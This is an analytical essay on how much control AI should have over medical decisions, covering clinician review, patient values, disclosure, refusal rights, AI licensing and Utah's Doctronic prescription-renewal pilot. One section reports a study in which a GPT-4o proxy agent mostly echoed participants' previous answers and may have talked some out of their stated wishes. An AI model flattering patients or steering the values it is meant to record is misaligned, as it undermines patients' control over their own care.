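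Parsons and Rodman also attach a condition that many hospitals would struggle to meet. According to UVA Research News, they think a clinician owns a decision only if he or she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. By this standard, a doctor who clicks through a long queue of AI orders does not own those decisions. If the hospital's doctors really think about only half of the 1,000 cases, only 500 patients receive what they are supposedly owed, and there is one extra serious injury for every 50 patients who receive it, instead of every 100. Whether a hospital or a manufacturer could answer for the AI's decisions instead is partly a legal question, but if one could, this argument for clinician control would be much weaker.

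### The doorman's other work

In an August 2026 Substack post answering the JAMA essay, Wachter compared doctors to hotel doormen. A manager who thinks a doorman's job is to open the door can install an automatic one, then discover that the doorman also called taxis, recognised returning guests and kept thieves out. Similarly, diagnosing and choosing treatments are the visible part of a doctor's job, and a hospital that automates them may lose other contributions that nobody had thought to list.

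*The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026) gives an example of such work. Chida now directs a training programme for junior doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital. As a medical student, she saw a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and concluded that she probably had irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the patient the same questions and reached the same conclusion. But he had known the woman for a long time and noticed that she was looking at the ground. When he asked what was worrying her, she said her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. They spent the next 15 minutes talking about the sister, the woman's fears and what the news meant for her own screening.

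Chida and her supervisor would have scored the same on a test of diagnostic accuracy, although he had done much more for the patient. Some of what he did may even have affected the patient's health, since closer screening could catch a cancer early. The hospital's figures wouldn't include that benefit, because they count injuries from wrong treatment decisions and not failures to ask about a sister.

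But the supervisor could have done all of this if an AI had made the diagnosis. An AI might also have learned about the sister by routinely asking about cancer in the family. In the reply that Wachter published on 2 September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study in which expert doctors rated an AI above physicians at taking family histories from actors. It is less clear that an AI would have seen she was frightened.

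Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy "wonderful" but inapplicable to medicine, because keeping doormen around "doesn't cause deaths". They have a point, since an unnecessary reviewer in a hospital may injure people, while an unnecessary doorman only wastes a salary. But Wachter was arguing that people tend to leave out some of a job's benefits when they describe it. The danger of unnecessary review doesn't show that the JAMA essay's list of five tasks is complete.

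They also ask whether doctors' other contributions will outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping doctors involved. This is closer to the right question, but it assumes that the hospital must leave decisions to doctors to keep those contributions. Just as the hotel can install the automatic door and keep the doorman, the hospital can let the AI decide and still pay doctors to sit with patients, notice what they aren't saying and alert someone when a treatment is going wrong. It would then keep most of the doctors' unnoticed work and have 30 injuries instead of 40.

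Hospitals employ doctors largely to diagnose and treat. If AI took over that work, hospitals might not keep paying doctors for the rest of what they do, such as noticing that a patient is frightened. If losing that other work seriously harmed more than ten patients in every 1,000, hybrid care would be better even judged only by outcomes. I know of no figure that would settle whether the harm would be that large, and it surely varies between a fracture clinic and a cancer ward. This worry is still the best practical argument for clinician control, because control over treatment gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors near patients. The argument would not apply to a hospital that guaranteed the staff in some other way.

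Wachter has narrowed his claim. He now agrees that AI will eventually be able to work out what matters in a messy real case, a skill many doctors had assumed would remain human. He disputes how much of medicine consists of other things, and whether patients will stop valuing those things as AI improves. He writes that reasonable people can disagree about this and that "time will tell".

Lantos (2026), a paediatrician and bioethicist, gives up even more of the doctor's old authority in *After the Aura*, published in JAMA in April. He argues that this authority drew on a mystique, or "aura", because doctors knew things that patients couldn't easily check. Patients can now check them with an AI, and Lantos doesn't want the mystique back. He thinks doctors will become interpreters and stewards who help frightened people make uncertain decisions, explain what the odds mean for a particular patient's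 life, and contradict the algorithm in front of the patient when they think it is wrong.

Interpreting helps the patient decide, so it doesn't entitle the doctor to decide for them. Contradicting the algorithm gives doctors control only if they can also change the treatment. That power benefits patients only if the doctors are right often enough, and in this hospital they are not. The stethoscope and the X-ray, which people also expected to replace doctors' judgement, gave doctors more information and left the decision with them. Lantos takes comfort from this history, but it is a poor guide to a machine that can make the decision itself.

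Lantos's own experience as a patient also counts against the idea that only a human can interpret. After episodes of a dangerously fast heart rhythm, he asked ChatGPT to describe his prospects first as an optimist and then as a pessimist, and found it "more helpful than the human doctors". He is a doctor and knew what to ask, so a patient who is too scared to ask anything might fare worse. Still, one would not expect a doctor to favor AI over other doctors, so his account is more persuasive than most anecdotes about chatbots.

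### Medicine as a promise to the patient

All of these arguments leave open the possibility that a good enough AI could take over. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule this out in principle. It builds on the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an "internal morality", meaning that its moral rules come from its purpose, the good of the sick person, and not just from laws or professional codes. Illness makes people dependent on someone with more knowledge. A clinician responds with what Pellegrino called an act of profession, a public promise to use that knowledge for the patient's good.

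Pellegrino says a clinician has to ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI can help with the first two questions. They regard the third as a moral question that takes practical wisdom and that only a moral agent can answer responsibly. They define a moral agent as one that understands moral norms, acts consciously and takes responsibility. They believe that an AI does none of these things and that larger datasets won't change this. So they would allow AI in medicine only under meaningful human control, with clinical judgement taking priority over the AI's output and clinicians keeping their authority.

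An AI may not be a moral agent, but neither is an insulin pump, and doctors don't break their promise to patients by prescribing one. A surgeon doesn't break it either by referring a patient to a colleague who gets better results. Unlike the colleague, the AI has not made the promise, but the people who choose it, set its limits and watch its results can. They may keep that promise best by leaving individual doses to the AI. Pellegrino's starting point, that medicine exists for the good of the patient, is also premise 5 in the argument for delegation. The two sides disagree only about whether every decision has to go through someone who made the promise.

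Omeljančiuk and colleagues further weaken their case by conceding that, where evidence shows that a tool reduces error in a clinical task, refusing without justification to use it would be a failure of professional responsibility. They add that an accurate output may not be right for the patient, so someone still needs to judge whether it is. That is a fair point about a diagnosis or a risk score, but it is much harder to apply to the hospital, whose figures are counts of injured people.

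The other arguments give clinician control a value that the hospital can weigh against ten injuries. This one is more like a prohibition, because if an AI must not decide what should be done, its results don't matter. Suppose AI-alone care harmed only one patient in 1,000 while hybrid care still harmed 40. Under a strict prohibition, the hospital would have to injure 39 more patients in every 1,000 to keep a promise to do them good. Hardly anyone would accept that, so there must be some number of injuries at which the prohibition no longer holds, and its defenders would have to explain why ten is too few.

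The case for keeping clinicians in charge is stronger where the decision isn't mainly about avoiding injury. A convicted person may have a claim to be sentenced by a human judge even if a program would be more consistent, because a sentence expresses blame, and it seems wrong for something that can't blame anyone to impose one. Changing an insulin dose expresses nothing of the kind. But a few medical decisions are more like sentencing, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, or whether to stop treating someone who can no longer speak for themselves. A family could reasonably feel wronged if a hospital switched off a relative's ventilator and no person had thought about whether it should. Telling them that the program makes fewer errors wouldn't do much to answer their complaint, partly because it is hard to say what would count as an error.

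## The case for putting the patient's control first

The outcomes view and the clinicians' view are both about whether the AI or the doctor should choose the treatment. People who put the patient's control first think an earlier question is what makes one outcome better than another. Which treatment is better depends on how much survival, pain, independence and money matter, and they think the patient should decide that.

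### Whose goal the ranking serves

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that read a cancer patient's records and gave the doctor a list of treatments, ranked by how much they were likely to extend life. Someone who would rather have six good months at home than ten months in and out of hospital got the same list as someone who would put up with anything to live longer.

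McDougall objected that the ranking served a goal the patient hadn't chosen, and that the program did nothing to make doctors or patients notice this. It is harder for a patient to argue with a list than with a doctor who says that living longer matters most, because the list looks like the right answer, worked out by a computer. She feared a return to the paternalism of the 1950s, with a program in the doctor's place. Her argument is much the same whether the goal comes from a software company, an insurer or the hospital.

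Watson only advised, so a doctor could still go through its list with the patient and pick a lower-ranked treatment. McDougall thought this brought the patient in too late, because they could only react to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. She wanted "value-flexible" programs that would identify what a patient cares about and rank the treatments accordingly. The automatic insulin system that Lakshman and colleagues studied does this in a small way, since patients choose its target glucose level. Hatherley points out in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning…?* (2024) that DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, is designed for good glucose control, although some patients would accept worse control to have fewer dangerous lows.

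### A choice between two treatments

Suppose a cancer has two treatments. Of every 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive, and 30 of the survivors have a lasting side effect, such as nerve damage in both hands. Of every 100 who have treatment B, 85 survive, and 5 of the survivors have the side effect.

Which treatment is better depends on how bad the side effect is. Let survival without it be worth 1 and death 0, and let d be the fraction of that value that the side effect takes away. One way to find a patient's d is to ask them to imagine that they already have the side effect, and to say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Someone who would accept a risk of 20%, but no more, has a d of 0.2. The treatments then score as follows:

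- A = 0.90 − 0.30d
- B = 0.85 − 0.05d

Compared with treatment B, treatment A saves five more people in every 100 but gives 25 more people the side effect. That is five extra side effects for each extra life saved, so A is better than B only for someone who thinks the side effect is less than a fifth as bad as death.

| Patient's d | Score for A | Score for B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
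| 0.1 | 0.870 | 0.845 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.840 | 0.840 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 0.780 | 0.830 | B |

An AI that maximises survival picks treatment A for everyone. This is the wrong treatment for a patient whose d is 0.4, even though the AI has made no mistake about the medical facts.

Suppose that all 1,000 patients in the hypothetical hospital face this choice, and that 600 of them have a d of 0.1 and 400 have a d of 0.4. If everyone gets A, 900 survive. If each patient gets the treatment that suits them, 880 survive, so 20 more people die, but 100 fewer have the side effect. Yet no patient had a reason beforehand to prefer A for everyone, because the 600 get A either way and the 400 would rather have B. Anyone who compared hospitals by survival rate would still rank this one lower for following its patients' preferences.

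People who think outcomes should decide can accept all of this and say that the hospital was measuring the wrong outcome, and that an AI that knew each patient's d would measure the right one. But suppose the AI correctly infers from everything a woman has said and done that her d is 0.4, and she asks for A anyway. Almost any doctor would give her A. If that is the right response, an AI can't settle the matter by predicting d accurately, because patients also have the authority to decide what their values are.

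Diagnosis involves similar judgements. A program may estimate the probability that a spot on a scan is cancer and recommend follow-up above a threshold that programmers often set. A patient who thinks missing a cancer is nine times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy should want follow-up whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) uses a threshold of 80% as an illustration. Taken literally, that would suit only patients who think an unnecessary biopsy is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and presumably few do.

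The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, whose work the article describes, considered having the AI set a personal threshold based on the patient's attitude to risk. They instead recommend that the AI report its probability and that a doctor who knows the patient's wishes decide about follow-up. Patients in focus groups also preferred to have a doctor involved. But a personal threshold would already reflect the patient's values, so the doctor would have to add something else, perhaps by noticing that the patient had misunderstood a question about risk.

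### Can an AI find out what a patient wants?

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied to McDougall that programs like Watson could take account of each patient's values, and were better able to do so than "overworked oncologists". He added that it would be just as wrong for a doctor to steer patients by presenting the options in a certain way, so the problem isn't specific to computers. McDougall accepts that doctors often fail to share decisions. Di Nucci also found Watson less worrying because it gave advice and left the decision to the doctor and patient, but this doesn't apply to AI-alone care.

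A ranked list can also help patients choose. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, points out that a patient with an unsorted list may have to ask the doctor to compare the treatments two at a time. Five treatments make ten pairs, and someone who is ill and frightened may be exhausted well before comparing them all. This is a good reason to sort the list, but not to sort it by survival. If the program asked patients about the side effect before sorting, it could save them the same effort and put B at the top for those who would want it.

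In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent to speak for them if they ever lost the ability to decide. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Participants chose the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and said in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation only after answering. The agent used their answers and comments from each scenario in the next one.

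The agent matched participants' original choices in 56 of 75 cases (75%). In nine others, it recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen and the participant then agreed with it, which brought reported agreement to 65 cases (86.7%). Counting those nine cases makes the agent seem much better than human proxies, such as relatives, who misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

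Even 75% overstates how well the agent did. In the full set of decisions that Sim and colleagues published, participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times. In 15 of those cases, the agent recommended whatever the person had chosen in the previous scenario. One participant complained that it was "very agreeable". A program that only repeated each person's previous answer would have matched 43 of the 60 choices in the last four scenarios, and the agent matched 44.

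So the agent was weakest at a proxy's main job, working out what someone would want in a situation they haven't spoken about. A newer model that used the whole conversation would probably do better, since this one used only the latest round of answers. The study also didn't compare the agent with a doctor, so Di Nucci could still be right about overworked oncologists.

The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. The agent may have helped people understand their own values, and one woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or it may have used fluent explanations to talk them out of what they wanted. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people again a week later without the agent. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for patient control, because an AI that influences the values it is supposed to measure could persuade a patient to lower d from 0.4 to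 0.1 and then truthfully report that the patient prefers A.

Some of what participants said still supports using AI to record people's wishes. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A clear record might have given her more control than her son did. Another participant chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios, although she knew it isn't very effective, so that her children would know they had tried. A doctor or an AI probably wouldn't guess that without asking her.

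### When nobody listens to the patient

Asking patients about their values doesn't give them control if their answers change nothing. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that human control takes more than a person who is able to intervene. The whole arrangement of software, staff and rules has to respond to the reasons of the people involved, so that what it does changes when their relevant values and intentions change. They call this condition "tracking". (They also require "tracing", meaning that at least one person understands what the system can really do and recognises their moral responsibility for it.)

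The two treatments offer a simple test of tracking. If a patient's d rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the system still recommends A, it isn't tracking that patient's reasons. A doctor's signature on the order helps only if the doctor would have changed the order.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that a system can't respond to reasons that nobody takes seriously. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when prejudice makes others doubt what a person knows, or when the person lacks the concepts to express it. A doctor who discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate commits the first kind. Women with postpartum depression faced the second kind before doctors had a concept for the condition.

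Their main example is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A long journey to a doctor or pharmacy can raise the score, although people in rural areas often have no choice. Hospital staff saw the high score of one woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, and discharged her without letting her explain. Her record turned out to include medicine for her pet.

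Scores like this can silence patients. Staff may treat a patient as a source of data and ignore what she tells them. After enough dismissals, she may doubt her own knowledge, or she may still trust it but keep quiet because she expects nobody to listen. Doctors also lose some control. NarxCare's scores are only advisory, but a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score may face legal trouble and even lose their licence. The software is only at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, yet in practice both doctor and patient may have little control.

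This is a persuasive criticism of NarxCare, but it isn't an argument against AI-alone care in particular, because doctors were involved throughout. Doctors also disbelieved patients long before they had risk scores. An AI that noticed the odd prescription, asked the woman about it and corrected her record would have responded to her reasons better than the staff who sent her home. Listening to patients also can't mean believing everything they say, because some people who ask for opioids do misuse them. The argument does support letting patients challenge what a system assumes about them before a decision takes effect.

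### Telling patients that an AI was involved

Patients can't question an AI's goal if they don't know that an AI was involved. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a student Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that American patients should learn when an AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Rodriguez relies on *Canterbury v. Spence*, which requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider material to the decision. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside service reads a scan. Rodriguez thinks the same principle covers an AI that shapes the judgement.

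Laws differ on whether patients must be told that AI is used in their care. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that American consent law doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that since August 2026 EU rules have required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI, and that Italy requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

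Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose the use of AI. Doctors don't tell patients which textbook, journal or half-remembered lecture influenced their advice, and he sees no reason to treat a program differently. He also argues that patients' wanting to know doesn't create a duty to tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay, but the doctor wouldn't be obliged to say. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on surveys. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites one in which 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

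But Hatherley limits his argument to programs that support a doctor's decision, and much of it depends on that limit. He thinks a program's built-in values pose little threat as long as the doctor knows them and discusses the options with the patient. In AI-alone care that conversation may never happen, and the AI is no longer like a textbook the doctor has read.

Rodriguez's rule may still leave out the information that patients need most. It requires acknowledgement of the AI's role but doesn't give patients a veto or a right to purely human care. A patient who hears only that "an AI helped choose treatment A" can do little with that, but if she also hears that the AI considered only survival and that treatment B has a much lower risk of nerve damage, she can ask for B.

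### Refusing an AI, or insisting on one

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley distinguishes a right to refuse care planned entirely by AI from a much broader right to refuse any use of AI.

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020) accepts a right to refuse, but finds Ploug and Holm's broader version implausible. They based it partly on rational worries about society, such as AI systems taking control of key institutions. By that reasoning, patients could refuse any medical practice whose social effects reasonably worried them. The paper also objects that this justification would require judging each patient's ideology or religion. A right to refuse could be hard to accommodate in practice too, because once scanners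 have AI built into them, a hospital might have to run a second set of machines for the people who refuse.

These objections are much weaker against a right to refuse AI-alone care, at least in the hypothetical hospital, which already has doctors who review treatment decisions. A patient who refuses accepts a 4% risk of serious harm instead of 3%. Competent adults may refuse surgery that would save their lives, so they should also be allowed to accept one extra percentage point of risk. If 50 of the 1,000 patients refused, there would be 0.5 more cases of serious harm on average, and the added risk would fall on people who had chosen it.

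The right to refuse AI costs more to uphold if nearly everyone else accepts it, because the hospital then has to keep doctors in practice for a few patients. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* considers patients' claims to parallel staff and systems less compelling for this sort of reason, and argues that hospitals should weigh them against safety, fairness and limited resources. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when the patient has a clinically reasonable alternative. Both points seem correct, so a real choice may become harder to preserve as AI improves. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) suggest a cheaper safeguard, a second opinion that doesn't have to come from a doctor. A second program that gave more weight to side effects might recommend B, and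 the disagreement would show the patient that there was a choice to make.

Some patients may want the AI to decide without a doctor, but for now they seem to be rare. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, all but three participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI if they might have a serious neurological disease, but all except one wanted a doctor to make the final decision. Respecting patients' control must include respecting a wish to leave the decision to a doctor.

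In the hypothetical hospital, the one person who preferred automated AI would have a strong case for getting it. Patients can't usually demand any treatment they like, because doctors don't have to provide useless or harmful treatment. But this hospital already has the AI, and a doctor who insisted on reviewing its decision would raise the patient's risk against their will. Putting the patient's control first is therefore a reason against requiring a doctor's review as well as against requiring AI.

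### What consent can justify

Consent can make AI-alone care permissible for someone who would otherwise have a complaint about it. Patients don't have to approve every decision separately. In the insulin trial by Nayak and colleagues, they could agree at the start to dose changes within limits that their clinicians had set. European data protection law protects people from certain fully automated decisions, but allows them to waive that protection by giving explicit consent. Hannah van Kolfschooten applies this protection to medicine in an article summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right…* (2024).

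Signing a consent form doesn't always give patients much of a choice, though. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes forms that patients have to accept before a clinic will treat them, and that few read or understand. Adding a sentence about AI to such a form would give patients no more control. To make a real choice, the hospital's patients would need to know how risky each arrangement is, what goal the AI pursues, and how to get a doctor's decision instead. They would also need to be able to change their minds, since someone who agrees to automatic dose changes at 50 may want something different at 75.

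Even a well-informed patient's consent doesn't excuse careless work by the hospital. A participant in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, worried that professionals would use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients. Hatherley has a similar worry about disclosure. If a program performs badly on people with kidney disease, the hospital should fix it or stop using it for those patients, not just warn them.

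When a patient arrives unconscious and can't consent, doctors normally try to do what the person would have wanted or, if nobody knows, what seems best for them. An AI that always chose A for these patients would be assuming that every one of them has a d below 0.2. If the hospital has no better information, it could at least ask other people who have had the same illness how bad the side effect is, and use their answers until the patient wakes up.

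## The case for delegating within limits

People who favour delegation within limits want control to pass to AI one task at a time, only as far as the evidence supports, and with someone able to take it back. A hospital then doesn't have to make a single, permanent choice between AI-alone care and hybrid care. It could let an AI renew blood pressure prescriptions this year, wait for better evidence before letting it change doses, and leave cancer treatment to doctors.

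The main argument for this view is that nobody knows in advance how well an AI will do with a particular hospital's patients. Suppose the hypothetical hospital treats 1,000 patients a month, and hybrid care seriously harms 40 of them. Its managers think AI-alone care is equally likely to harm 30 or 60 a month. If they had to commit to one option for a year, they should keep hybrid care, because it would harm 480 patients, while AI-alone care would harm 540 on average.

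Now suppose the managers can spot a bad result after one month and switch back. AI-alone care would then harm 360 patients in the good case and 500 in the bad one (60 in the first month, then 40 a month for 11 months). The average is 430, so they should try it. Being able to switch back makes delegation worthwhile even for managers who are far from sure the AI is better, provided they notice the problem quickly and still have doctors who can take over.

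### A licence for an AI

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a way of doing this in JAMA in April 2026. By August, Wachter and Emanuel were arguing in public about whether doctors improve on an AI's decisions, but they had already agreed on how an AI should earn permission to make them. They want it to hold a licence, as a doctor does. Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, how this would work for an AI giving primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

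1. The AI takes the exams that American doctors take. It has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any specialty exams that apply.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does. Clinicians review its cases, and it has to perform adequately over a set number of patients.
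3. It receives a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It hands over any case that looks serious or falls outside its range.
4. The licence lasts a year or two, with monitoring throughout, and then needs renewing.

The licence therefore expires unless somebody renews it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) had proposed a similar scheme five months earlier, with more ways to end a licence. According to Penn LDI, the AI would have to take updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, demand changes to the model, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. A hospital could also switch off a licensed AI if its local results fell below a set standard.

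The exams are probably the weakest part of the plan. Language models could already answer medical licensing exam questions at a passing level in 2023, so the exams would exclude few of today's models. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, points out that such tests are a poor measure of how safely an AI would prescribe in everyday practice. Bergman seems to agree that local results matter more. He cites a sepsis prediction program from the records company Epic to show that a vendor's good reports don't guarantee good performance with a hospital's own patients.

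Bergman's example also gives the AI less autonomy than his argument requires. He says AI can make up for the shortage of doctors only if it works with little or no supervision. But the AI in his example can't prescribe without a clinician, so it is still at A2 for prescribing, and the rural clinic has hardly any clinicians. The licence would have to be broader to solve the shortage.

The comparison with doctors has another weakness. A doctor who passes an exam in May is the same person in December, but by then a developer may have replaced the model behind an AI several times. A licence that covered every update would allow untested models, while one that covered only the tested version would keep patients on an outdated model. Regulators could retest each version, but they can't speed up supervised practice as they can an exam.

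### Writing the limits down

A licence needs to specify what it permits. Liu and Liu, who devised the five-level scale, propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what an AI may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the place where the AI will work, and lists the remaining risks.

For example, the insulin software that Nayak and colleagues tested might have a scope of practice that lets it change a patient's dose within the range the clinician chose, as long as the patient has reported a glucose reading that day. The safety case could include the trial's good results, but it would also have to include the caveat that a trial this small could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake.

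Liu and Liu want an AI to lose some or all of its permission when the conditions for that permission are no longer met. If a patient reported no reading, the insulin software would withhold that day's change. If several patients' readings looked wrong, the clinic could move the software down to A2, so that a clinician approved each change, or suspend it altogether. Nobody would first have to prove that the software had hurt someone, which is an advantage over waiting for complaints. It is unclear whether hospitals could manage this. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system alike, how much work the documents create, and whether patients get better care.

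### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has the best-documented attempt to delegate prescribing in stages. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI made by the company Doctronic. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

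The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of about 190 drugs it may renew includes birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national record of prescriptions for a more recent one, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or there are signs that the drug may be causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time, so patients keep the right to refuse care from the AI alone.

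The doctors' role shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | A3 |

In August 2026 the programme was still in phase one, although news reports often describe it as AI prescribing without doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. It also reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in phase two, although the agreement requires a review of them all. The Office's director can amend the company's plan in writing, so both accounts may be right. Checking only 10% would leave about 900 of those 1,000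 patients without the review that the state had promised.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare also reported the programme's results for its first five months, published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. In the 28% of cases that the AI didn't approve, doctors agreed with it 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

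For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve. In phase three, those 22 would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 5–10% sample would catch one or two of them. The danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a doctor who wants more information hasn't concluded that the drug is dangerous. About three months into the programme, the state reported on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had notified it of a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements it had seen carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk.

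Still, the 97% figure is generous, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either doctor approves it. A fairer test would have two doctors judge each request without seeing the AI's answer, then check whether the AI agrees with a doctor as often as the doctors agree with each other. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review.

Agreement with doctors is a process measure. The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. That order is sensible for safety, but it means the programme will reach A3 before anyone knows whether it helps patients stay on their drugs.

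### What Utah's doctors object to

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the programme only after it launched. The members argued that every refill requires checking the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without these checks patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

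The next day, the state refused the Board's demand for immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the plan if it missed its safety benchmarks. These points answer the demand for suspension well enough, but not the Board's argument about refills, which is an objection to phases two and three.

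The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to that argument two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the AI to see each patient's full medical record, not only a list of drugs dispensed by pharmacies. The Office accepted that a full record would help, but argued that ordinary renewals often happen without one. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can extend some prescriptions on their own. Requiring full records would also exclude many of the patients who most need the service, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. So the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free appointment, and document why any patients decline.

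The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and it weakens the Board's argument, because the Board's letter describes how doctors should handle refills rather than how they usually do. But the Office admitted that national data on how closely doctors review each refill are limited, and that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats.

Its assurance that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most is also doubtful. Earlier in the same memo, its examples of why records matter include kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. All three kinds of drug are on the list.

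Public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards led the Office to propose tighter limits. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor, and would see a doctor at about 90 days. Specialists had vetted the list before the launch and missed flecainide, so the state had good reason to consult the Board earlier. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) took a milder line than the Board and urged it to press for strong safeguards.

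### When the regulator does nothing

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to go much further. Its model bill would create a new kind of licensed healthcare provider, a company that treats patients through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without anyone supervising the individual case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, and neither passed. The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September.

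The Cicero Institute's bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (version 2.0, 2026), shares several features with the JAMA proposal. A new provider gets a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time the state can restrict it to certain diseases or places, cap its number of patients, and require doctors to confirm a set number of its decisions. To get a full licence, the provider has to show that its AI does at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human in the same specialty. It reports on performance every year, and the state can suspend its licence if safety gets worse.

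The two plans differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the JAMA proposal, the AI's licence runs out. Under Cicero's bill, if the state hasn't decided on a complete application within 90 days (120 if it needs an ethics review), the company automatically gets a provisional licence if it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. In version 2.0 this licence lasts for another 90 days or until the state decides, so patients could spend three months under the care of an AI that no official had approved. This clause removes the protection patients get when a busy regulator does nothing, just as the step from A2 to A3 removes the protection they get when a busy doctor does nothing.

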